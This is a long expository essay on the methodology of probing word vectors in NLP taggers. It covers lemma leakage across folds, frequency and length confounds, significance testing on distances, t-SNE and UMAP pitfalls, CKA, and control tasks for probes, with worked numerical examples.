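A logistic regression can exploit this only to a degree. It has 65 parameters, far too few to store a separate answer for every lemma in 5,000 sentences. It can still benefit when large groups of listed words share a feature, such as a set of verb endings.

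In a related task, however, shared lemmas had a large effect. *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection* (Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty, 2021) tested systems that produce an inflected form from a lemma and a list of grammatical features. A system trained on the German plural *Kinder* ("children") can easily produce the dative plural *Kindern*. Otherwise it has to choose among several possible plural endings for *Kind*. Across 90 languages, average accuracy was 0.88 when forms of the same lemma could occur in both training and test data, and 0.58 when they could not. Two systems that had tied at 0.90 fell to 0.76 and 0.53.

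Even though both probes use the same folds, shared lemmas can distort the comparison between the taggers if one set of vectors benefits from them more than the other. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found a case where this reversed a ranking. They trained a probe to spell out words from the embeddings of language models. One model, CharacterBERT, computes its word vectors from characters, as the tagger does, while RoBERTa has no direct access to spelling. With a random split, the probe spelled 43.0% of whole words correctly from RoBERTa's vectors and 28.2% from CharacterBERT's. When Itzhak and Levy removed training words that had similar vectors to a test word or shared its lemma, the scores fell to 9.9% and 12.9%, which put CharacterBERT ahead.

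Something similar could happen with DsDs. If its character-based vectors for forms of the same lemma are closer together than the base tagger's, its membership probe gains more from having related words in the training folds. The vectors would have changed, but they need not contain information about the dictionary. The higher membership score would come from how the dictionary was compiled, combined with a better grouping of related words.

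### Frequency and length

A word's frequency also helps predict whether it is in a dictionary. The tagger studies take their Wiktionary lists from *Wiki-ly Supervised Part-of-Speech Tagging* (Li, Graça and Taskar, 2012), which measured how much of nine languages' annotated text Wiktionary covered. Even for Greek, where Wiktionary listed relatively few of the word types, it covered more than half of the tokens. Li and colleagues attribute this to contributors' preference for frequent words, and the trend was even clearer when they grouped words by frequency. Plank and colleagues also note that frequent words are more likely to be in the dictionary. UniMorph probably follows frequency less closely, since it lists whole tables of inflected forms, including rare ones.

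Word vectors often reveal how frequent a word is. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) cites earlier work in which logistic regression separated very rare words from all others using only the direction of their vectors, and its own experiments showed that the direction shifts gradually with frequency. *FRAGE* (2018) attributes such effects to training, which updates the vectors of frequent words more often. Over a whole training run, these vectors moved about twice as far as those of rare words.

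The tagger's character-based vectors should show less of this effect. Those studies used a separate embedding for each word, whereas the character-level LSTM uses one set of weights for all words and computes the same vector for a given spelling however often the word occurs. The vectors can still contain some information about frequency. Frequent words contribute more to the loss, so training fits the weights to their spellings more closely. Frequent words are also usually shorter, and the probes showed that the vectors contain information about length.

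Plank and Klerke chose word length as a probing task that does not require a dictionary. But if short words are more often in the dictionary, the two probing tasks are connected, because vectors that contain more information about length will also contain more about membership. A made-up vocabulary of 500 short and 500 long words shows how large the effect could be. In this example, the dictionary lists 300 of the short words and 100 of the long ones, the character-based vectors contain nothing relevant except length, and the probe predicts "listed" for every word that appears to be short.

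If the base tagger's vectors identify length correctly for 80% of the words in each group, the probe labels 500 words as listed, and 260 of them really are. It labels the other 500 as unlisted and is right about 360. The F1 scores are

$$F_{\text{listed}} = \frac{2 \times 260}{500 + 400} = 0.58, \qquad F_{\text{unlisted}} = \frac{2 \times 360}{500 + 600} = 0.65$$

and macro F1 is 0.62. (The calculation assumes that mistakes about length are equally common for listed and unlisted words.) If the DsDs vectors identify length correctly for 90% of the words, the same calculation gives 0.66. DsDs would beat the base tagger on membership, and both would be far above the majority baseline of 0.38, although neither set of vectors contains any information from the dictionary beyond what length reveals.

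In real dictionaries, the relationship between word length and membership may be weaker or even reversed, since UniMorph lists many long inflected forms. A probe can use the relationship in either direction. The actual DsDs vectors contained more information about length than the base tagger's, so part of their advantage in predicting membership could have come from length.

It is unclear why the dictionary should make length easier to predict. DsDs may learn more about spelling in general, including word endings and word length. Alternatively, it may learn less, because the character-level LSTM receives a smaller correction when a dictionary entry already indicates the right tag, so its weights may stay closer to their random starting values. Even a random LSTM computes different vectors for different strings, and a longer word updates its state more times, so information about length could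 be present before training and partly disappear as the network specialises in tagging. Plank and Klerke describe the untrained vectors as having no predictive power for the probes, but their comparison does not include a probe on an untrained network, which would test this.

On either explanation, the rise in length scores suggests that the vectors changed broadly. The membership result may be one consequence of that change, in which case it is not evidence that dictionary information in particular reached the vectors.

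### Membership and grammatical content

Even if DsDs kept its advantage after better folds and careful matching, the probe would show only that the DsDs vectors are better at separating listed from unlisted words. A dictionary is useful to a tagger because of what its entries contain. The membership task puts "play" and "the" in the same class because both are in an English dictionary, but the entry for "play" lists NOUN and VERB, while the entry for "the" lists DET. A tagger could encode perfectly whether each word has an entry without encoding any of the parts of speech listed there.

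Training could produce this separation, because unlisted words may train the character-level LSTM more strongly than listed ones, and a probe might detect that difference. The membership score would rise whether the dictionary's content had reached the LSTM or had displaced what the LSTM would otherwise have learned.

A higher score could also reflect a real grammatical improvement that matters for tagging. If a dictionary contains mostly verbs, vectors that distinguish verbs from nouns more clearly will also make membership easier to predict. Kaushal and Mahowald showed how closely spelling and grammar are connected. About 12% of English words contain "y", but 85% of adverbs do, and a probe that received only grammatical features predicted letters much better than the random control. The membership score cannot separate influences such as spelling and grammar.

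### Better splits and targets

Plank and Klerke's existing taggers are enough to address several of these problems. The simplest change is to keep all forms of a lemma in the same fold, as Kaushal and Mahowald did for English. UniMorph gives the lemma of each form it lists, but unlisted words need another source, and many low-resource languages have no lemmatiser (a program that finds the lemma of a word). Itzhak and Levy's results suggest that removing similar words from the training data may be a substitute. For CharacterBERT, removing the 20 nearest neighbours of every test word lowered the score from 28.2% to 12.9%, and also removing words with the same lemma lowered it no further. They found the neighbours using the model's own vectors, so their method would give the base tagger and DsDs different training words. Grouping words by similar spelling would make the comparison fairer.

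Random splits are still used, for example in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), which probed token embeddings for the tokens' letters, training on a random 90% of the data and testing on the rest. When training and test data share lemmas, *Morphological Inflection* (2023) recommends reporting scores separately for test items with seen and unseen lemmas. Doing this for the membership probe would show directly how much related words contribute. If DsDs led only on words with relatives in the training folds, its lead would probably be due to the grouping of related words.

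One could control for frequency and length by pairing every listed word with an unlisted word of the same length and similar frequency, and dropping words that have no partner. This would also make the classes equal in size, so chance would be a macro F1 of 0.50. The technique was available at the time. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single … vector*, which Plank and Klerke cite, balanced the classes in all their probing tasks. One task was to predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, which is normally greater in longer sentences. They chose sentences so that depth and length were unrelated, and a classifier given only the length then scored 18.1%, barely more than the 17.9% from always guessing the most common depth. The same check would work for the tagger, with a classifier given only a word's length and frequency. If it still predicted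 dictionary membership after the matching, the pairs would have been matched too loosely.

In their tense task, Conneau and colleagues also kept the verbs whose tense had to be predicted from occurring in both training and test data. A classifier based only on which words a sentence contains still reached 77.7% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, because other verbs in the sentence often have the same tense. Separating lemmas has a similar limitation. The classifier can no longer learn from *allenavo* how to classify *allenate*, but it can still learn from other verbs in *-avo* how to classify *allenavo* if the dictionary favours verbs with that ending.

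Adi and colleagues had a related difficulty when they probed sentence vectors for whether a sentence contained a given word. When they drew absent words at random from the corpus, their classifiers tended to memorise words as present or absent. They solved this by using only absent words that were present in other sentences, so that the word alone did not reveal the answer. This solution does not work for a membership probe with one fixed dictionary, because each word is either always listed or always unlisted. It could work with taggers trained on different, randomly chosen dictionaries.

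The most informative change would be to have the probe predict a word's grammatical properties, such as whether it can be a verb, or its tense, case or gender, rather than whether it is in the dictionary. Data for such tasks already existed in 2019, when *LINSPECTOR WEB* (Eichler, Şahin and Gurevych) presented an online tool with 16 word-level probing tasks, including gender, case and tense, for 28 languages. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) used two of these tasks, grammatical person and the number of grammatical tags a word carries, to compare the layers of models that process text as images. The five languages tested include Greek and Spanish, which are also in the tagger study.

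For the tagger, it would be best to train such a probe on some words and test it on others that are in neither the dictionary nor the tagger's training text, using labels from hand-annotated text. Plank and Klerke's hypothesis predicts a benefit beyond the dictionary for such unfamiliar words. If the DsDs vectors predicted the parts of speech of these words better than the base tagger's vectors did, this would support the idea that training had carried grammatical information into the spelling component. If the DsDs vectors predicted dictionary membership better but parts of speech no better, the dictionary would have changed the vectors without making them more useful for tagging unfamiliar words. A better score on parts of speech could also mean that existing information had become easier to extract, so it would help to measure how much adding the DsDs vector improves a probe that already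 has the base tagger's vector.

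## Plotting distances between word vectors

Plank and colleagues also measured how far apart the character-based vectors of adjectives, nouns and verbs lie in each tagger, which did not require training a classifier. This comparison concerns the parts of speech in the dictionary entries, whereas the membership probe concerned only whether a word has an entry.

### Distances within and across parts of speech

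The measure was *cosine distance*, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

$$d(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. Suppose that "walked" has the vector (3, 4), "talked" has (4, 3) and "table" has (4, −3), all of length 5. For "walked" and "talked", $a \cdot b$ is 24, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For "walked" and "table", $a \cdot b$ is 0, so the distance is 1. Vectors that point in opposite directions have the maximum distance of 2. The length of a vector makes no difference, so (6, 8) is at distance 0 from (3, 4).

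For each of 19 languages, Plank and colleagues drew 1,000 adjectives, 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs from the words with pretrained embeddings, taking their parts of speech from a dictionary. They computed the distances between words within each class and across classes, and averaged them over three training runs. They expected the better tagger to have smaller distances within a class and larger ones across classes.

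Plank and colleagues showed the results as density plots (smoothed histograms), with one curve for each tagger. DsDs tended to have smaller distances within a class and larger distances across classes than the base tagger. They reported that both differences were statistically significant in all languages (p < 0.01), and concluded that the dictionary had changed the vectors in a way that favours tagging.

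The two kinds of distance moved in opposite directions, so the DsDs vectors did not simply crowd together. That would have shrunk all distances, including those between nouns and verbs.

The separate plots for verbs are harder to interpret. Plank and colleagues describe the DsDs curves as moving left "or towards flatter spread", and they treat both as signs that verbs had become more homogeneous. But a flatter curve means the distances vary more. Infinitives and past participles might, for example, have formed two tight groups that moved apart. That could help a tagger, but it would make verbs less homogeneous as a class.

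The distances also don't track accuracy. DsDs did worse than the base tagger in four of the 21 languages with accuracy results. If the 19 languages are a subset of those 21, they include at least two of the four, and the distances differed significantly in those languages too.

### The significance test

Plank and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the distances from both taggers together and checks whether one tagger's distances tend to rank higher. In effect, it estimates how often a randomly chosen DsDs distance is smaller than a randomly chosen base distance. If the taggers do not differ, this figure is 50%.

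In each language, the test compared $n$ = 2,997,000 within-class distances from each tagger. If all of these were independent, the standard error of the estimated share would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n + 1}{12\,n^2}} \approx 0.00024$$

so a share of 50.07% would already give a p-value below 0.01. Such a difference would be far too small to matter. Plank and colleagues do not give an effect size, so the p-value alone cannot rule this out.

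The distances are not independent either. The 999,000 distances between verbs include every pair twice, since the distance between *allenavo* and *allenate* is the same in both directions. The remaining 499,500 are all calculated from the same 1,000 words, so if the vector of one verb moves, 999 distances change. Forms with the same lemma or ending probably move together, which further reduces the independent evidence.

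The small number of training runs is a more serious problem. Two base taggers trained from different random weights will have somewhat different vectors, and with millions of distances the test would probably find a significant difference between them too. A difference can be attributed to the dictionary only if it is larger than the usual variation between runs. With three runs of each tagger, there are only 20 ways to divide the six networks into two groups of three, so a permutation test, which compares the actual division with all the others, could not give a p-value below 0.05 for a single language.

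Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they compare distances between brain responses to a set of stimuli in several people. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, resample the stimuli and the people instead of treating each distance as a separate observation. For the taggers, words would take the place of stimuli and training runs the place of people. A suitable effect size would be the difference in separation,

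$$\Delta = (\bar d_{\text{across}} - \bar d_{\text{within}})_{\text{DsDs}} - (\bar d_{\text{across}} - \bar d_{\text{within}})_{\text{base}}$$

where $\bar d$ is a mean distance. The test would then work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 words from each class with replacement, and use the same words for both taggers. (Drawing whole lemmas would take account of related forms.)
2. Draw training runs of each tagger with replacement.
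3. Recompute Δ, leaving out the distance between a word and a copy of itself, which is always zero.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain Δ is.

Resampling words and runs together overstates the uncertainty, because it counts random noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by also resampling each factor alone and combining the three variances:

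$$V = 2\,(V_{\text{words}} + V_{\text{runs}}) - V_{\text{both}}$$

For example, suppose the choice of words contributes a variance of 1, the runs 4 and noise 2, for a true total of 7. Resampling only the words gives 1 + 2 = 3, resampling only the runs gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The formula returns 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7.

Three runs are still too few to estimate how much runs vary. The standard test in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, a software package for such comparisons, requires data from at least 12 people. Training 12 taggers of each kind would take little compute, since the networks are small and learn from only 5,000 sentences.

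Each of the 19 languages has its own taggers, so one could also count the languages in which DsDs did better, as with the membership probe. If the dictionary had no effect on separation, the chance of a positive Δ in 15 or more of them would be just under 1%. Such a count would have been more convincing than p-values based on millions of distances. Plank and colleagues describe a clear trend across their plots, so the effect may well be real, but its size is unknown.

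Even a large effect would be shown only for listed words, because the classes came from a dictionary. An unlisted Italian verb in *-avo* would probably move with the listed ones, since the vectors depend on spelling, but a verb with an unusual form might not. Repeating the measurement on unlisted words, with classes taken from hand-annotated text, would test this.

### Mapping the vectors in two dimensions

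Unlike a density plot, a map with one dot per word could show which words moved, such as a group of participles splitting off from the other verbs. However, drawing the map requires reducing each word vector from 64 numbers to two.

*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, maps word vectors onto two dimensions with a linear projection. It subtracts the average vector from all the vectors and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to this one that accounts for most of the remaining variation. A word's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the map.

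Two words that are far apart on a PCA map are at least as far apart in the full space, but two that overlap may differ in a direction that the map leaves out. If the character-based vectors vary mostly with word length, the map could separate short words from long ones and hide differences between parts of speech. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use PCA to look for clusters, even though it is less suitable for this than t-SNE or UMAP.

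*t-SNE*, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep neighbours together. It first converts distances between the full vectors into neighbour probabilities. For words $i$ and $j$,

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

t-SNE sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each word so that every word has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the researcher chooses. It then averages the probabilities from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$. It places the words on a plane, calculates corresponding probabilities from their positions, and moves them in small steps until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

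Several mathematicians have proved that t-SNE will show clusters if the data contain sufficiently distinct ones. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. This is because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the fraction's numerator and every term in its denominator by $\exp(-C / 2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels out.

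Suppose that words of the same class are at distance 1 and words of different classes at distance 2, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives 101 and 104, or distances of 10.05 and 10.20. The classes are now barely distinguishable by distance, but the t-SNE plot is exactly the same.

Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the *silhouette score*. If $a$ is a word's average distance to its own class and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other class, the score is

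$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

In the example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.015. The average silhouette score could also serve as an effect size for the taggers.

The theorem requires nearly as many dimensions as there are points, and the tagger's vectors have only 64. The effect is weaker in lower dimensions but does not disappear. When Bergam and colleagues took 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and reduced them with PCA before applying t-SNE, the plots were no longer identical, but data with very different degrees of separation still produced similar ones.

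Small changes to the data can also change a plot greatly. With 200 points at almost equal distances from each other, changing the squared distances by about 1% produced completely different plots. In a test on sentence vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 artificial points halved the silhouette score of the plotted articles.

Plank and colleagues wanted to know whether classes had moved further apart, but t-SNE discards much of the information about distance, so it is a poor choice for comparing the two taggers. The two maps could look alike even if DsDs separated the classes much better, or look different because of changes that hardly matter. The density plots avoid this problem because they use distances calculated from all 64 numbers.

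*UMAP* links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. *Ptolemy* (2026) sensibly advises reading nearby points as similar, distant points as unrelated, and the axes as meaningless. A gap twice as wide does not mean twice the difference. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point, but it also drew nearly the same clusters for strongly and weakly separated data. Both methods often show clusters where the data have none, according to *DRtool* (2025).

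Even the neighbours on a map can be wrong. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved that for most possible patterns of neighbours among $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the logarithm of $n$. Two dimensions are therefore not enough for large data sets. Relationships between words are less random than most of these patterns, but Snoeck and colleagues obtained a similar result for data with clusters. If a map of the tagger's vectors shows a group of verbs, the next step is to check whether they are also close together in the full space.

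### Comparing separately trained networks

We cannot measure how far *allenavo* has moved by comparing its vectors in the two taggers directly, because the coordinates of separately trained networks do not correspond. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) point out in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* that there is no reason for a given unit in one network to match the same unit in another. For example, reordering the 32 units in one direction of the character-level LSTM leaves the tagger's output unchanged if the weights are rearranged to match.

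Distances between words are more useful because they stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. If the vectors for "walked" and "talked" are (3, 4) and (4, 3), rotating them by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). The cosine distance between the two words is still 0.04. But the cosine distance between the old and new vectors for "walked" is 1, so the word would seem to have changed completely although its relationship to "talked" is the same.

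Stretching, however, does change distances. Suppose a verb has the vector (0.1, 0.3) and a noun has (−0.1, 0.3). The cosine distance between them is 0.2. If another network has the same vectors but with the first number three times as large, the distance rises to 1. The next layer can cancel this by using weights a third as large for that number, so the tagger would produce the same tags. Stretching of this kind could account for some of the greater separation in DsDs, even if the vectors contain no additional information. An ordinary logistic regression could also compensate by changing its weights, so its predictions need not improve.

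*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that stretching should nevertheless count as a difference, because the directions with the largest variation tend to be similar across networks and because scale affects how a network learns. Stretching matters if the question is how prominent parts of speech are in the vectors, but not if it is whether a linear classifier with enough training data could predict parts of speech from them.

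*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares networks by the distances between their word vectors. The researcher calculates a table of distances between the same words in each network and correlates the two tables, without having to match the networks' units. The researcher can also correlate each table with a hypothetical one that contains 0 for two words of the same class and 1 for words of different classes. A higher correlation with this table for DsDs would mean that parts of speech account for more of the arrangement of its vectors.

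A further table could list differences in word length, which the DsDs vectors also predicted better. Parts of speech often differ in typical length, so the separation between classes may partly reflect length. Comparing only words of equal length would show how much of the separation remains.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) is unaffected by rotation and stretching. It finds a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the base tagger's vectors and another of the 64 numbers in the DsDs vectors that correlate as strongly as possible across words. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are 64 correlations. Their average is a simple measure of similarity.

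This average counts important and unimportant directions equally. One variant, SVCCA, first removes the directions with little variation. Morcos and colleagues instead give more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original vectors. With this measure, they found that image networks trained on the same task from different random initialisations differed considerably in their later layers.

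Kornblith and colleagues proposed *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which ignores rotation but not stretching. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' vectors for the same words, one word per row and with the column averages subtracted, then the linear version is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top} X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top} X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top} Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by rotation and overall size.

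"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, and the CCA measures between 1.4% and 15.1%. The difference was much smaller for transformers, where all the measures worked reasonably well.

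With several runs of each tagger, one could compare the CKA scores between pairs of base taggers with those between a base tagger and a DsDs tagger. If the scores between base and DsDs taggers were consistently lower, this would be good evidence that the dictionary had changed the character-based vectors by more than chance variation in training does, but it would not show whether the change involved parts of speech.

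### Using plots and probes together

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used both visualisation and probing on networks trained to solve arithmetic problems such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). One network's vectors had only two dimensions, so the researchers could plot them exactly, without PCA or t-SNE. The plots showed that the network combined two numbers and an operator by moving each to a different region of the plane, adding the results, and squeezing the sum back into a fixed range.

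A second network, a 15-unit relative of the LSTM, read the problems one symbol at a time. Hupkes and colleagues plotted each unit's activity and saw two units change sharply when the network had to switch from addition to subtraction. The weights of the output layer suggested that one of these units hardly affected the answer. Plots of single units also cannot reveal information that is spread over several units.

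Hupkes and colleagues therefore proposed two ways the network might solve the problems. It could work out each bracket separately or keep a running total. After the 3 in the example, the value inside the current bracket is 2 − 3 = −1, while the running total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. They trained linear probes to predict both values from the network's vectors after every symbol. On 5,000 problems with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket values.

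Plots of the probes' predictions then showed where the running-total explanation was incomplete. The true total stays constant for several symbols and then jumps, but the predicted total changed gradually at every symbol. The predictions were also poor for problems with many brackets towards the end. The network evidently used something close to, but not exactly, a running total.

A similar study of the taggers could test whether verbs are closer together in the distance plots for DsDs because its character-level LSTM has learned their endings better. One could train a probe on each tagger to predict from the forward LSTM's final states whether a word can be a verb, and then apply it after every letter of *allenavo*. If this explanation is right, the predicted probability should rise more steeply at *-avo* in DsDs than in the base tagger, including for verbs that are not in the dictionary.

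## Testing probes with randomly labelled words

A probe that recognises verbs from a tagger's character-based vectors may succeed partly because of its own training. If the vectors make individual words easy to tell apart, a flexible classifier can memorise which of them are verbs, and its score is then weak evidence of how the vectors represent parts of speech. Researchers check for this by running the same probe on an untrained network or by training the probe to predict random labels.

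### Untrained networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares LSTMs trained on several tasks, including translation and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), with LSTMs left at their random starting weights. Zhang and Bowman trained a probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, to predict the parts of speech of words in *Wall Street Journal* text, using all, 10% or 1% of the labelled sentences. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent on an untrained LSTM and on the language model trained on the most text. The baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training sentences.

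| Labelled sentences used | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When trained on all the sentences, the probe did almost as well on the untrained LSTM as on the language model. The untrained network had learned no grammar, but its vectors still varied with the word and its context. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had memorised which combinations of words went with which tags. With 1% of the sentences, it had too few examples to do this.

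To test the explanation, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector. These probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. The trained networks' advantage at tagging therefore can't come from keeping more accurate information about the neighbouring words.

The tagger study needs an untrained baseline too. Even with random weights, the character-level LSTM should give words with the same ending somewhat similar vectors, because the last few letters influence its final forward state the most. A probe could use this similarity to predict dictionary membership before the tagger has learned anything.

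The same baseline could help explain why the dictionary made word length easier to predict. One would save the vectors from a set of random starting weights, then train both taggers from those weights. If length is easiest to predict from the untrained vectors, harder from those of DsDs, and hardest from the base tagger's, the dictionary probably kept the character-level LSTM closer to its starting point. If length is hardest to predict from the untrained vectors, training adds information about length, and adds more with a dictionary.

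### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels. For each word type $v$, they independently drew a random label $C(v)$, with probabilities proportional to the real tag frequencies, and gave that label to every token of the type.

In "The children play in the play", for instance, "play" might randomly get the label "determiner", and "the" might get the label "number". Both tokens of "play" then have the label "determiner", whatever their context.

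A probe that learns the real task can work out that "talked" is probably a verb because its vector resembles that of "walked". In the control task, the two words have unrelated labels, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its label separately. It can only guess the labels of words that did not occur in its training data. If 95% of the test tokens belong to types from the training data, and guessing is right for 10% of the others, even perfect memorisation gives only 95.5% accuracy.

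*Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that builds word vectors from characters and then passes them through two layers of LSTMs. The labels were the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English. These are the results for the first LSTM layer, in percent:

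| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, compressed to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The linear probe and the probe with a 1,000-unit hidden layer are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the larger probe also learned nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. A small number of frequent words make up much of any text, so a probe can get most tokens right without memorising most types.

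Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity considerably and barely lowered accuracy. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, randomly sets some of the numbers to zero during training. It did not reliably help. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech.

The results were less clear on a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. The control task randomly assigned each word type a rule, which was to choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real dependencies. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher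 may prefer the less selective probe in such a case, since the simpler one may miss information that is there.

### Comparing layers

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer predicts parts of speech slightly better than its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with a linear probe and added an untrained LSTM:

| Vectors | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
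| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second leads by 5.4 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe guesses a word's tag from which word it is. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy doesn't mean that it represents parts of speech better.

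ELMo's second layer is also only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained LSTM. That LSTM received ELMo's trained character-based vectors as input, which partly explains its high score. But random labels were 10.5 points harder to learn from the second layer than from the untrained LSTM, so the probe on the second layer must have relied less on word identity.

This argument is plausible but indirect. The control task measures how well a probe can memorise when it has no alternative, not how much it memorises when it could learn a general pattern instead. The 71.2% for the first layer therefore does not estimate how many real tags the probe got right by memorising, and subtracting it from 97.2% does not give the share that comes from grammar.

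### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves a control task as well as possible. For a word from the training data, it returns the label the word had there. For any other word it returns the most common label. If a share $u$ of the test tokens belongs to new types, and the most common label is right for a share $m$ of those, the table's accuracy is

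$$1 - u(1 - m)$$

With $u$ = 5% and $m$ = 15%, this is 95.75%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that selecting probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, and ask why a researcher should want that, since people also learn words by memorising them. They also object that random labels remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the task hardly resembles natural language. They recommend the most accurate probe available because, in terms of mutual information, learning a task is no different from extracting the answer from the vectors.

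The lookup table is a weaker objection to selectivity than it sounds. On real parts of speech it would resemble Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag baseline, which reached 89.9%, so its selectivity would probably be negative. That would alert a researcher to a problem with the probe, which is the purpose of the measure. The objection is stronger against treating selectivity as a score to maximise, because a probe can become more selective just by becoming too weak to memorise, without revealing anything new about the vectors.

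The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. The larger probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that ELMo does not make, and that the linear probe was less able to do this. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so using it carries less risk of misjudging what the vectors contain. A few examples of one kind of error can't show which interpretation is right.

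Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between informative vectors and a probe that has learned the task, because a probe's error depends on both. They also compared control tasks with the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which randomises the vectors instead of the labels. They report that the two criteria "highly agree" over more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, but the rank correlations were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They consider these correlations good because two versions of the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other the probe's loss, correlated no better. It seems more natural to conclude that the ranking of probes depends heavily on how they are scored.

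The most direct challenge comes from an experiment in *Probing via Prompting*. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) left the language model GPT-2 unchanged and trained 200 vectors to place before its input, so that GPT-2 itself would output a word's part of speech. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

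| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random labels | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the reset copy, prompting scored barely higher on the real tags than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common one. By that standard, it learns very little on its own. But it also learned 74.48% of the random labels on the intact GPT-2, so its selectivity was 19.80, the lowest of the three, which points to the opposite conclusion.

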